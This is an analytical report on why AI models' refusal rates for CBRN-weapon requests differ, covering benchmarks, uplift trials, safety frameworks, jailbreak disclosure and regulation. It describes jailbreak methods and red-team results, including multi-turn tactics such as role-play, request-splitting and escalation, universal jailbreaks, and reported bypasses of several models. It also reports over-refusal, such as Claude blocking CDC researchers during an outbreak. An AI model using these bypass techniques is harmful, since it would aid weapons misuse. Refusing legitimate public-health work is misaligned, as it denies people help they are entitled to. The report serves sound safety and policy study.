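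Size alone doesn't explain the differences in refusals any better, because developers tend to reserve their strongest safeguards for their most capable models, which are usually also their largest. Comparing Haiku 5.5 with Opus 5 would test the effect of size, because Anthropic gave both the same filters. If size were decisive, Haiku 5.5 should refuse far less than Opus 5.

None of these tests measure account enforcement, because they record only whether a model answers, not what happens to the account afterward. A developer whose model is mediocre at refusing might still stop a long weapons project that needs hundreds of answers if it bans accounts quickly and accurately. Only the developer has the records to show whether its bans stop such projects, and it would need to estimate how many similar accounts went unnoticed as well as list its successful bans.

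## Why the difference persists

By the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were both using classifiers against biological weapons, and Anthropic had published its method, so other developers had one to copy. A year later, SecureBio still measured refusal rates from 5.6% to 96.4%. Newspaper investigations and company statements document several reasons for the difference, but mainly for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For Mistral and DeepSeek, whose models refuse least, outsiders have to infer the reasons from what the companies do.

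### The cost of refusing legitimate users

Users notice a mistaken refusal at once and may switch to another provider. The Wall Street Journal published an investigation of ChatGPT's answers about biological weapons and poisons on 25 July 2026, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). Hundreds of users had asked such questions since the previous summer. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Executives had reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because that would block health researchers. Digital Trends similarly reports that the executives worried about people in public health and drug discovery who rely on the answers.

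Both outlets were summarising the Journal, which relied partly on unnamed insiders, so the evidence for this motive is direct but second-hand. The motive also fits only some of the test results. GPT-5.5 answered almost half of BioTIER's high-risk prompts in July 2026, which fits a company that dislikes refusing. But the same model refused 57.9% of the harmless protein-design prompts in RefusalBench, and OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of LatchBio's routine tasks. OpenAI may have configured ChatGPT, which the Journal was writing about, differently from the API, which those tests used.

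Anthropic had the opposite problem, according to Digital Trends, which reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with the work of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who needed to work with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. The only source is this second-hand account, which gives no details of the requests or of any delay. If the account is accurate, this was a serious over-refusal, because the users were public-health staff dealing with an emergency. Anthropic's vetted access exists for users like these, so either the CDC researchers did not have it or it did not cover what they needed.

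Anthropic knowingly accepted that its safeguards for Claude Fable 5 would block legitimate questions. When it released the model in June 2026, it diverted almost all biology queries to a less capable model. In August, Anthropic reported that a rewritten classifier had cut these diversions by about 85%, mainly for everyday health and educational questions. Fable 5 still does not handle requests in virology, toxicology or molecular design, so it is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic started with such a broad filter partly for commercial reasons. Waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

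Fear of losing users may explain why a developer stops at a refusal rate of 70%, but it does not explain a rate of 10% well. On BioTIER, GPT-5 refused 73.4% of the high-risk prompts and still answered nearly all the harmless ones. Mistral's models refused about 10%, so Mistral could probably have refused several times as many without troubling most users. Scientists who do dual-use research would have lost some useful answers, but there is no public evidence that Mistral weighed that loss.

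### Staff time and priorities

Computing power is no longer much of an obstacle, since Anthropic estimates that its latest classifiers add about 1% to the cost of running a model. Staff time is a bigger obstacle. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cyber safeguards in the month before the launch by moving people from various teams. The biology update then took several more weeks, because Anthropic had to rewrite the classifier's rules, consult experts, produce new training data, and retrain and check the classifier. A smaller company would have to take such people away from work that makes its model more capable.

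How a company responds to a reported weakness is the best evidence of its priorities. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, including redacted evidence that the model had given clear guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but the company did not answer the institute's survey that year, so it may have safety staff whom outsiders don't know about.

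Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. Plain requests, at least, are quick to block. Google's filter raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of high-risk biology prompts by 28 points in under two months.

Publicity may have encouraged Google to act. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation from April, describes an 8,000-word answer in which Google's Deep Research tool explained how to make a virus that had once caused a pandemic. Google told the newspaper that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious requests, including the one about the virus. Google's filter appeared in SecureBio's results only after the article. This timing suggests,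 but doesn't prove, that Google gave biology a higher priority after the article.

A developer might also doubt that the effort is worthwhile. According to Digital Trends, researchers at Cisco got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's AI threat research, told the Journal that no model can be completely protected from a persistent user. But incomplete protection can still make an attack much harder, as FAR.AI's results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggest.

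### Thresholds that each company sets for itself

Most large developers promise stronger safeguards once a model becomes dangerous enough, but each company sets its own threshold. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' published safety frameworks on 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve documents would have scored 54%, so competitors have already made many of the missing commitments.

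The threshold for acceptable risk is often the vaguest part of a company's framework. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" without a way to measure severity, and use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development. Two companies could therefore see the same test results and make opposite decisions about a classifier without either breaking its own rules.

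These scores measure companies' written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The standard is also demanding for such a young industry, and one of the researchers, Siméon Campos, had helped propose it. So the scores are better evidence that companies have a lot of discretion than that any particular company uses it badly.

Four of the nine companies in the 2026 AI Safety Index had no framework: Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Mistral and DeepSeek are also near the bottom on BioTIER. Without a framework, a company has no formal threshold at which it must add a classifier. But the lack of a framework may be a sign that a company gives safeguards low priority, rather than a separate cause of weak refusals. A framework also doesn't guarantee strong safeguards, as xAI's case shows.

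Companies can also change their commitments. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. If other companies link their refusal policies to competitors in the same way, one permissive developer could give the rest a reason to loosen theirs.

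GPT-5 shows how quickly a model's risk rating can change. When OpenAI launched it in August 2025, the company treated the model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry and added safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could help a novice cause severe harm. The Decoder, citing the Journal, reports that OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn while employees were still finding problematic answers. Digital Trends reports that the later GPT-5.6 models are rated High. Neither report explains what evidence justified lowering GPT-5's rating.

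Thresholds also affect which old models stay available. When New York Times reporters asked Claude about a microbe that threatens crops, it refused and suggested switching to an earlier version, which answered in detail. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said this was intentional because older models are less likely to provide harmful information. This makes sense if the danger depends mainly on a model's ability, but it means that a company's older model can answer a question its newer one refuses.

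Anthropic's documents show that thresholds explain much of the difference between its own models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Thresholds may also explain differences between companies, but this is an inference. To test it, someone would have to apply two companies' thresholds to the same model and see whether they required different safeguards.

### Whether the answers are dangerous

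Some companies may refuse less because they believe the answers do little harm. Scientists gave The New York Times more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots discussed biological weapons. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google said the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google added that its biologists had judged some of the answers harmless and publicly available. Sanderford said there was a great difference between text that sounds plausible and what a person would need to act.

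Several biosecurity experts were more worried. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, tested an unreleased chatbot for its developer and said it gave him parts of an attack plan he had not thought to ask about. The company then added some safeguards, but he considered them insufficient. The scientist who received the 8,000-word answer from Google said it contained errors but could still have significantly helped someone with malicious intent. Even if every fact in an answer is public, the answer can save an attacker the work of finding the right facts and putting them in order.

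The disagreement depends partly on who the attacker is. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could make a virus by following instructions, but worried about experienced people with the same tools. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, said that experienced people often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make one, and that answers about logistics could help them. An answer that is useless to a novice could therefore help a virologist. Much of the developers' testing has focused on novices.

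The conversations show what chatbots can produce, but not how often, because worried scientists chose which ones to share. One of those scientists, Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants companies to restrict far more biological information to approved users. He has also consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright.

Anthropic has provided some evidence about real users. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that in September 2026 the company said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support the development of biological weapons. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* describes five cases, three involving viruses and two involving toxins. In one, users wanted help with a grant application for research that would make a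 virus more virulent. The application looked civilian, but Anthropic found that the work would take place at a military facility.

These users seem to have been trained researchers, which supports Palacios's and Kuhn's concern. Anthropic can't be sure what they intended, though, and acknowledges that harmful biology is hard to distinguish from work on vaccines or on how viruses spread. In another case, Anthropic first noticed the request because the user had come through a reseller, not because of what the request said, so a test of refusals would have missed the safeguard that worked.

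The three companies that answered the newspaper made much the same argument, yet their models refuse at very different rates, so disagreement about danger doesn't explain their ranking. Such disagreement may explain more about Mistral, whose leaders consistently downplay the risks of advanced AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers. Any effect of this attitude on Mistral's refusal rates is an inference.

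### What happened when novices used the models

Controlled studies of uplift could settle part of this argument. In *Measuring mid-2025 LLM-assistance on novice performance in biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without help from language models. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with the models and 6.6% of those without. If the groups were as equal as possible, that is 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76.

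With so few successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. The uncertainty in the difference of −1.4 percentage points is

standard error ≈ √(0.052 × 0.948 ÷ 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 ÷ 76) ≈ 3.8 points

so the 95% interval runs from about −9 to +6 points. The models might have done nothing, or they might have almost doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to more than 12%. The trial does show that in mid-2025 most novices failed with or without a model. It measured only the full sequence with these two figures, however, and The Star reports that research of this kind, including a study backed by AI companies, found that chatbots can help novices learn certain laboratory skills.

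Gupta and colleagues studied planning instead of laboratory work and covered all four kinds of weapon. Their 527 non-experts wrote attack plans for scenarios with a fixed target, weapon and budget. Depending on the field, participants could have taken a college course or two in the subject, but none could have a degree in it. Technical specialists and experts in terrorism or security graded the plans.

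Only the radiological plans met the researchers' strict definition of "material uplift". On at least one measure, the model had to raise the grades by at least 10% of the scale, and the rise had to be statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. These conditions had to hold both when people used the model from the start and when they used it only to revise a plan.

| Weapon | Material uplift | Model-assisted plans with instruction rated expert-level | Average estimated chance of delivering the weapon |
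|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% |

An expert-sounding answer is weak evidence of uplift. Specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level about equally often in the chemical and radiological fields, but it improved only the radiological plans enough to count as uplift. The strict definition of uplift may also have hidden smaller gains in the other three fields. Revised chemical plans, for instance, improved in their practical aspects but not in their science.

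Biology showed the least uplift in this study, yet Anthropic's first classifiers and Google's filter concentrated on it. Biological weapons may still deserve the strongest safeguards, because a contagious disease could kill far more people than a radiological device. But companies that filter only biology leave out the one field in which the study found a clear effect.

Amazon ran the study on an early version of an unnamed model. After seeing the results, the company added training against radiological misuse and updated its filters, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The experts graded plans that nobody carried out, so their estimates of success are informed guesses. The nuclear scenario covered smuggling material across a border, not building a bomb.

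Neither study can show that newer models are safe. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and a more capable model might help novices with the steps where most of them failed. Amazon's result is hard to apply to other companies' models because nobody outside Amazon can tell how capable its model was. Newer models that lack safeguards probably still provide radiological uplift, since they should be at least as good at the same planning, but this is an inference.

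Companies have published little to fill the gap. The Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model the institute assessed. Anthropic says its capability assessments show that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. If that is right, the 2025 trial is already a poor guide to what the strongest models can do without safeguards.

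### Harm that falls on other people

A developer loses money when a biologist frustrated by refusals cancels a subscription. If a user carried out an attack, most of the harm would fall on people who had never dealt with the company. Economists call such harm an externality and expect companies to spend too little on preventing it. This explanation would apply to every developer, but it is inferred from the incentives, since no company has said that it reasons this way about weapons.

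Liability could make developers pay for some of the harm their models cause. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that it might discourage a company from looking for problems, because a written record of a known weakness could help someone prove negligence. In April 2026, OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm linked to advanced AI, while Anthropic lobbied against it. OpenAI withdrew its support after a public backlash. Their lobbying shows that liability matters to the companies, but it doesn't show that liability has made any of them ignore a jailbreak.

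Outsiders who find weaknesses often can't press for a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes for reporting CBRN jailbreaks. Researchers must apply, sign a confidentiality agreement and submit their findings to be graded by criteria they can't see. They may then be unable to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their usual programmes for reporting security flaws. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, where they can't explain a method and aren't promised a reply.

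Both writers stand to benefit from better channels, since Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. Most of their claims are about public rules that anyone can check. They describe Meta differently from the Future of Life Institute, which credits the company with bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks. The two accounts may refer to different programmes.

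US law puts little pressure on AI companies. No US law requires them to restrict or disclose questions about planning weapons or attacks, according to Herald Business' account of the Journal's investigation. OpenAI suspended the accounts the Journal described but did not report them to the authorities. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*, the company told the Journal that it reports users when it finds an imminent and credible risk.

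Europe and California regulate companies' risk management frameworks rather than their models' refusal rates. According to Stelling and colleagues, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria for managing risk. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. Stelling and colleagues mention no minimum refusal rate in either. The California rule could even encourage vague frameworks, because a company that makes few specific commitments is less likely to violate them.

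New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027, so it sets no minimum yet. The accord that six American technology companies signed with the White House in September 2026 covers internal controls and outside auditors, and it is voluntary, so it sets no binding minimum either. If Herald Business is right about US law, Illinois has no minimum either. IBTimes UK, however, describes the same gap as a federal one, so the Journal's reporting may not settle what individual states require.

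### The restriction of Claude Fable 5

Strong pressure can change a company's safeguards within weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to it and to Claude Mythos 5, the version with looser safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The order followed a report from Amazon researchers who got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

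Anthropic maintains that the jailbreak was minor. In its tests, less capable models such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the demonstration. This is the company's own account, but it is consistent with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 the following month.

Other effects went beyond one classifier. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes a letter in which the US commerce secretary said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Anthropic also opened a channel for anyone to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality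 agreement, but its programme for CBRN jailbreaks remained closed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this difference to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk.

The case is a poor precedent for CBRN policy. The government acted on a cyber problem in one of the best-protected models, without an agreed standard for which jailbreaks were serious enough to justify action. A rule that punished any reported bypass would mostly affect companies whose models attract the most scrutiny. It could also discourage outsiders from reporting weaknesses if a small finding might shut down a product for weeks.

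### What might narrow the gap

A shared test would at least let buyers and governments compare developers on the same requests. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard is one proposal, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest using BioTIER in public criteria for grading jailbreaks. They also support a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that Anthropic published in the summer of 2026 with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic's June draft scored jailbreaks on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easily others could find them. Amazon's finding would score low for added ability if Anthropic's tests are right, while a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons could score high on all four criteria.

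The main objection to a shared test is that developers may train their models to pass it, and keeping the prompts secret to prevent this makes the results harder for outsiders to check. A test that counts only refusals would also reward a model for refusing legitimate requests from the CDC. Any minimum standard would therefore need a limit on over-refusal, and scientists who do dual-use research would have good reason to dispute where that limit was set.

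Procurement rules could give developers a commercial reason to pass such a test. A government, hospital group or cloud reseller could buy only models that refuse a minimum share of dangerous requests and stay below a maximum rate of refusing harmless ones. This would influence companies that ignore voluntary standards but want large contracts. However, a developer might add safeguards to the version it sells to those customers and leave its public service unchanged. The rules also wouldn't affect someone using downloaded weights, and strict requirements could exclude small developers that can't afford the testing.

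More disclosure would help outsiders find and compare weaknesses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to accept reports all year, publish their grading criteria, and let researchers describe a jailbreak in general terms once it has been fixed or a set period has passed. They also propose an independent organisation that would receive reports, warn every affected developer at once and publish how long each took to respond. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the CERT process.

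Unlike most software flaws, a jailbreak may still work in many close variations after a developer blocks one wording, so publishing even a general description could help attackers. For open-weight models, delaying publication of a jailbreak might protect nobody, because a company can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Companies have also resisted fixed duties to report users. According to IBTimes UK, they argue that flexible responses let them deal with threats without disrupting legitimate research. That concern would be reasonable if a law covered every question about a pathogen, but it is much less so for a user who has asked how to carry out an attack.

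Independent audits could show whether companies keep their promises. Seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the Future of Life Institute found almost no fully independent review of safety tests. Some developers pay the outside testers who examine their models, which gives the testers a reason to avoid offending them. A public fund or a levy on all developers could pay the testers instead.

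Auditors would also need precise commitments to check. If a company writes in its framework only that it "may consider" a safeguard, an auditor can't find a breach. The most useful audit would extend to records of blocked requests and banned accounts. But the company would then have to show outsiders its users' conversations, including hazardous material and the unpublished work of legitimate scientists.

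## Why the rankings disagree, and how to read an older result

In October 2026, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of the requests in one biology test, while some other versions refused all of them. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the versions shared the same underlying model and differed only in their safeguards. In the test, an agent tries to get hazardous sequences past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. OpenAI's normal filters blocked every request. The 2.1% result came from turning the biological filters off, which left only the model's own refusal training. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters. A version with neither safeguard refused none.

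GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore have ranked first or last, depending on which version a tester received. The set-ups of the published comparisons of commercial models differ at least as much as those versions do.

### The studies side by side

Most of these studies send a model one message at a time. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared single messages with whole conversations. Both researchers work at Cisco, which sells networking and security products. The table lists their study alongside the five main comparisons from 2025 and 2026.

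| Study | Tested | Models and access path | Domains | Effort to get an answer | Judge | Harmless requests | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Spring 2025 | Ten commercial models; host of the two Llama models not listed | CBRN, some explosives | Three wordings, one try each | Two people | 180, results unclear | Attack success rate |
| FORTRESS | 2025 | 26, closed and open-weight | CBRNE, political violence, crime | Prompts that experts tuned on models of early 2025 | Three models with a list of questions | One for each harmful request | Average risk score |
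| RefusalBench | May 2026 | 19, through APIs | Protein design | Plain requests, five tries each | Several models | 47 | Refusal rates, Youden's J |
| BioTIER | April to July 2026 | 52, mostly through APIs | Biology | Plain requests, ten tries each | API codes, then three models | 144 | Refusal rate |
| FAR.AI leaderboard | July 2026 | Four flagships and three older models, through APIs | CBRN, explosives, cyberattacks | 1,500 fixed jailbreaks | One model with a checklist | None | Universal jailbreaks and their cost |
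| Conley and Chang | By May 2026 | 15 closed models, without product filters | Many harms | Single messages and adaptive conversations | Labels from Cisco's own testing | None reported | Attack success rate |

Refusing 70% of plain biology requests is very different from resisting 70% of jailbreaks, so subtracting figures across rows of the table is meaningless. Even the table's two attack success rates measure different things, because Kumar and colleagues asked only about weapons.

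Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines four public tests, including a version of FORTRESS, with a new test that uses common jailbreak techniques. The company tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally with no filter, as a motivated attacker might. This makes clear how each model was accessed, but the index mixes CBRNE weapons with other harms such as cyberattacks and child abuse, so it can't be used to rank models on CBRN alone.

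The way Artificial Analysis combines the two halves of the score also matters. Its weighted mean gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones, whereas Youden's J gives them equal weight. On BioTIER in May, Grok 4.20 had a slightly higher J than Claude Opus 4.7, at least 75.5 against 74.2. Suppose that refusals counted twice as much as answers. Even with the top of Grok's range for harmless requests, the scores would be

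Claude Opus 4.7: (2 × 95.5 + 78.7) ÷ 3 ≈ 89.9

Grok 4.20: (2 × 80.2 + 97.8) ÷ 3 ≈ 86.1

Claude Opus 4.7 would now lead, although neither model had answered a single prompt differently.

### Results that seem to contradict each other

Grok 4.20 separated harmless protein-design requests from dual-use ones better than any other model in RefusalBench. Two months later, Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to break of the four flagship models FAR.AI tested. The difference in model version explains less of this disagreement than the difference in what the tests cover. RefusalBench covers only biology, the one field in which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, so the two tests don't conflict on biology.

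They also measure different skills. LatchBio reports that a later model, Grok 4.6, identified an experiment's purpose instead of refusing every task that involved a toxin. It helped with neutralising toxins but declined to redesign them. A model that judges requests by their purpose can be very useful to honest scientists but may be easier to mislead with a false purpose. xAI advertises that Grok 4.6 was the only system to score above 50% on both of LatchBio's measures, but a model could do that and still carry out almost half of the hazardous tasks.

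Gemini 3.1 Pro's results also appear to conflict. Its refusals of BioTIER's high-risk prompts rose to 73.5% in July 2026, but that same month FAR.AI put the cost of a universal jailbreak at about $278. Google's new filter explains both figures because it mostly stops biology requests. BioTIER contains only biology prompts, and the jailbreaks FAR.AI used for its estimate all worked in other fields.

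Over-refusal looks rare in BioTIER and common in RefusalBench, mostly because their harmless prompts cover different topics. All of RefusalBench's harmless prompts ask for protein-design work, but only six of BioTIER's 144 concern protein engineering. A model that refused only those six would still have answered 96% of the set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused three of the six, compared with 32.3% of the harmless prompts in RefusalBench. Six prompts are too few for a firm comparison, but there is no evidence here that the two tests' results conflict for protein work.

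It is less clear why Kimi K2.6 was so strict in RefusalBench and so lenient in BioTIER. To find out, someone would have to send both sets of prompts through one service.

A tester who needs only one success may find no difference between products. In the spring of 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They obtained an attack plan from each in under 12 hours, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*. Two plans involved explosives and two targeted the electricity grid, so they mostly fall outside CBRN.

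FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's or OpenAI's flagship that July, but this doesn't contradict the investigators' result. The investigators used chat products instead of an API, adapted to each reply and needed only one plan, while a universal jailbreak had to work on three-quarters of all requests. Their test shows that a persistent person could get past all four products, but it didn't measure how much harder one was to get past than another.

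### Single messages and conversations

Conley and Chang provide the clearest evidence that test conditions can change how models rank. They put 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They also analysed 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 466 attacks across 97 conversations per model. In a conversation, the attacker could respond to a refusal by rewording the request, breaking it into parts, taking on a role or escalating gradually.

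Attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% on single messages and from 7.89% to 88.30% in conversations. The table lists nine of the models in order of single-message rate.

| Model | Single messages | Conversations | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
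| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |

The other six, four Claude models and two small versions of GPT-5.4, had rates between 12.18% and 16.20% in conversations.

Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off and Nova 2 Lite had almost equal failure rates on single messages but were 80 points apart in conversations. Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-worst rate on single messages and the best in conversations. GPT-5.4 matched the Claude models on single messages but failed about 1.5 to 2.2 times as often in conversations. A buyer who used only the single-message results to choose a model for a product that allows conversations would have made several wrong choices.

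The two halves of the study used different sets of requests, so the change from one column to the other doesn't measure the effect of conversation alone. A longer conversation is unlikely to have made all three Nova models so much safer. Single messages succeeded most often when they asked for hate speech, profanity or specialised advice, and the Nova models may have refused those requests less often than the ones made in the conversations. Conley and Chang describe their analysis as comparative rather than causal. To isolate the effect of conversation, they would have needed to test the same requests in both forms.

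Small differences in the conversation column are also less certain than they look. The usual margin of error for a rate *p* from *n* independent attempts is

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For Claude Opus 4.5, 466 attacks give a margin of error of about ±2.9 points. But each conversation contained nearly five attacks, and attacks in the same conversation probably tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, each conversation would count as one observation, and the margin would grow to ±6.3 points. The eight models between 7.89% and 16.20% would then be hard to tell apart, but Gemini 3 Pro's 73.35% would still be far above all of them.

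The rates are the share of individual attacks that succeed, whereas an attacker cares whether any attack in a conversation succeeds. If each of the 4.8 attacks in an average conversation had an independent 11.16% chance of success, at least one would succeed in about 43% of conversations with Claude Opus 4.5. If attacks in a conversation always succeeded or failed together, the figure would be 11%. The true figure depends on how successes cluster within conversations, which can't be determined from the published rates.

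Turning on reasoning made as much difference as a change of developer. With reasoning on, Grok 4.1 Fast's rate fell from 88.30% to 43.47% in conversations and by about ten points on single messages. Conley and Chang used the same tests for both settings and treat them as one model with optional reasoning, so a table that listed only "Grok 4.1 Fast" could contain either number. Reasoning settings also affect comparisons between studies. SecureBio ran BioTIER at the highest reasoning setting available, which may have produced more refusals than many customers see.

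The kind of attack mattered much less on average than the model. Average success rates across all 15 models ranged from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play, but within each of the five kinds of attack, the best and worst models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart.

Cisco's summary of the study combines these results with its earlier test of eight open-weight models, in which attacks in conversations succeeded two to ten times as often as single messages and reached 92.78% against Mistral Large 2. Cisco concludes that weakness in conversations is a general property of leading models. All 15 closed models sometimes failed, which supports the claim, but the three Nova models did better in conversations than on single messages. Cisco also suggests that the gap tends to be wider at companies whose public statements emphasise capability over safety. The new study offers too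 little evidence to establish this, because it covers only five companies and OpenAI's own models differ widely. Cisco also sells a product for protecting AI systems from such attacks.

#### What the Cisco study can show about CBRN

The study covers many harms besides CBRN weapons. The categories it tests in conversations include murder, attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions, illegal use of forests and content about brands. Most categories have five attacks per model, so one more success changes a model's rate in that category by 20 percentage points. Conley and Chang warn against treating rates from such small samples as reliable for a single model. Their overall figures are therefore evidence about how well models resist persistent users in general, and can't show how the 15 models rank on CBRN requests.

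News coverage blurred this distinction. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, put an attack success rate of 88% in the headline. On biological weapons, the article describes how Cisco's researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. But the 88% in the May report is the rate for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off, and it covers every kind of harm in the conversations. A reader could easily conclude that 88% of bioweapon requests to a leading chatbot succeed, which neither result shows.

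Conley and Chang also tested the models without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product may have. This may make little difference for hate speech, but developers have built their strongest filters specifically for biological weapons. Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 11.16% could therefore be too high for biology requests in Anthropic's own products. It could also be too low for chemical requests from a skilled attacker, since the report gives no separate rate for those requests.

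### What can change after a test

The simplest reason a result goes out of date is that the developer releases a new model. FAR.AI's July results for Grok 4.5 are weak evidence about Grok 4.6, and a successor can be worse, as Grok 4.5 was in most domains compared with Grok 4.3. The old result still applies to the old model, and others can check it as long as the developer keeps that model available. A successor may also answer expert questions more accurately than the old model. SecureBio reports that early versions of GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. The model's scores exclude questions it refused, so they indicate what someone might gain from the answers it does give.

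A provider can also point an alias to a new model version. Two studies that name `mistral-small-latest` may therefore have tested different models, so one is not necessarily a repeat of the other. If the researchers recorded the day of each test, a reader may be able to look up which version the alias pointed to. Using a dated snapshot instead avoids the problem.

A snapshot does not protect against changes to a hosted safeguard, such as the one Google made for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These changes can happen quickly. When SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra, it first received access on 26 October and received updated configurations eleven days later, on 6 November. Those changes came before the release on 17 November, but OpenAI could make similar ones to a released model without telling customers. The most reliable way to detect a change is to resend the same prompts through the same access path and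 record any codes the API returns for blocked requests.

None of the three changes affects a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, so anyone with the same file and settings can repeat a 2025 test years later. The model may still become less safe in practice as attackers find new jailbreaks.

### How to read an older result

A reader can work through an older figure in this order:

1. Find the exact model. Check whether the name is a snapshot or an alias, and whether the developer still sells that version.
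2. Find the access path and settings, including filters, system prompt and reasoning. A result from an API may not apply to a chat product or a downloaded copy.
3. Check whether the figure covers only CBRN requests, and which of the four kinds of weapon.
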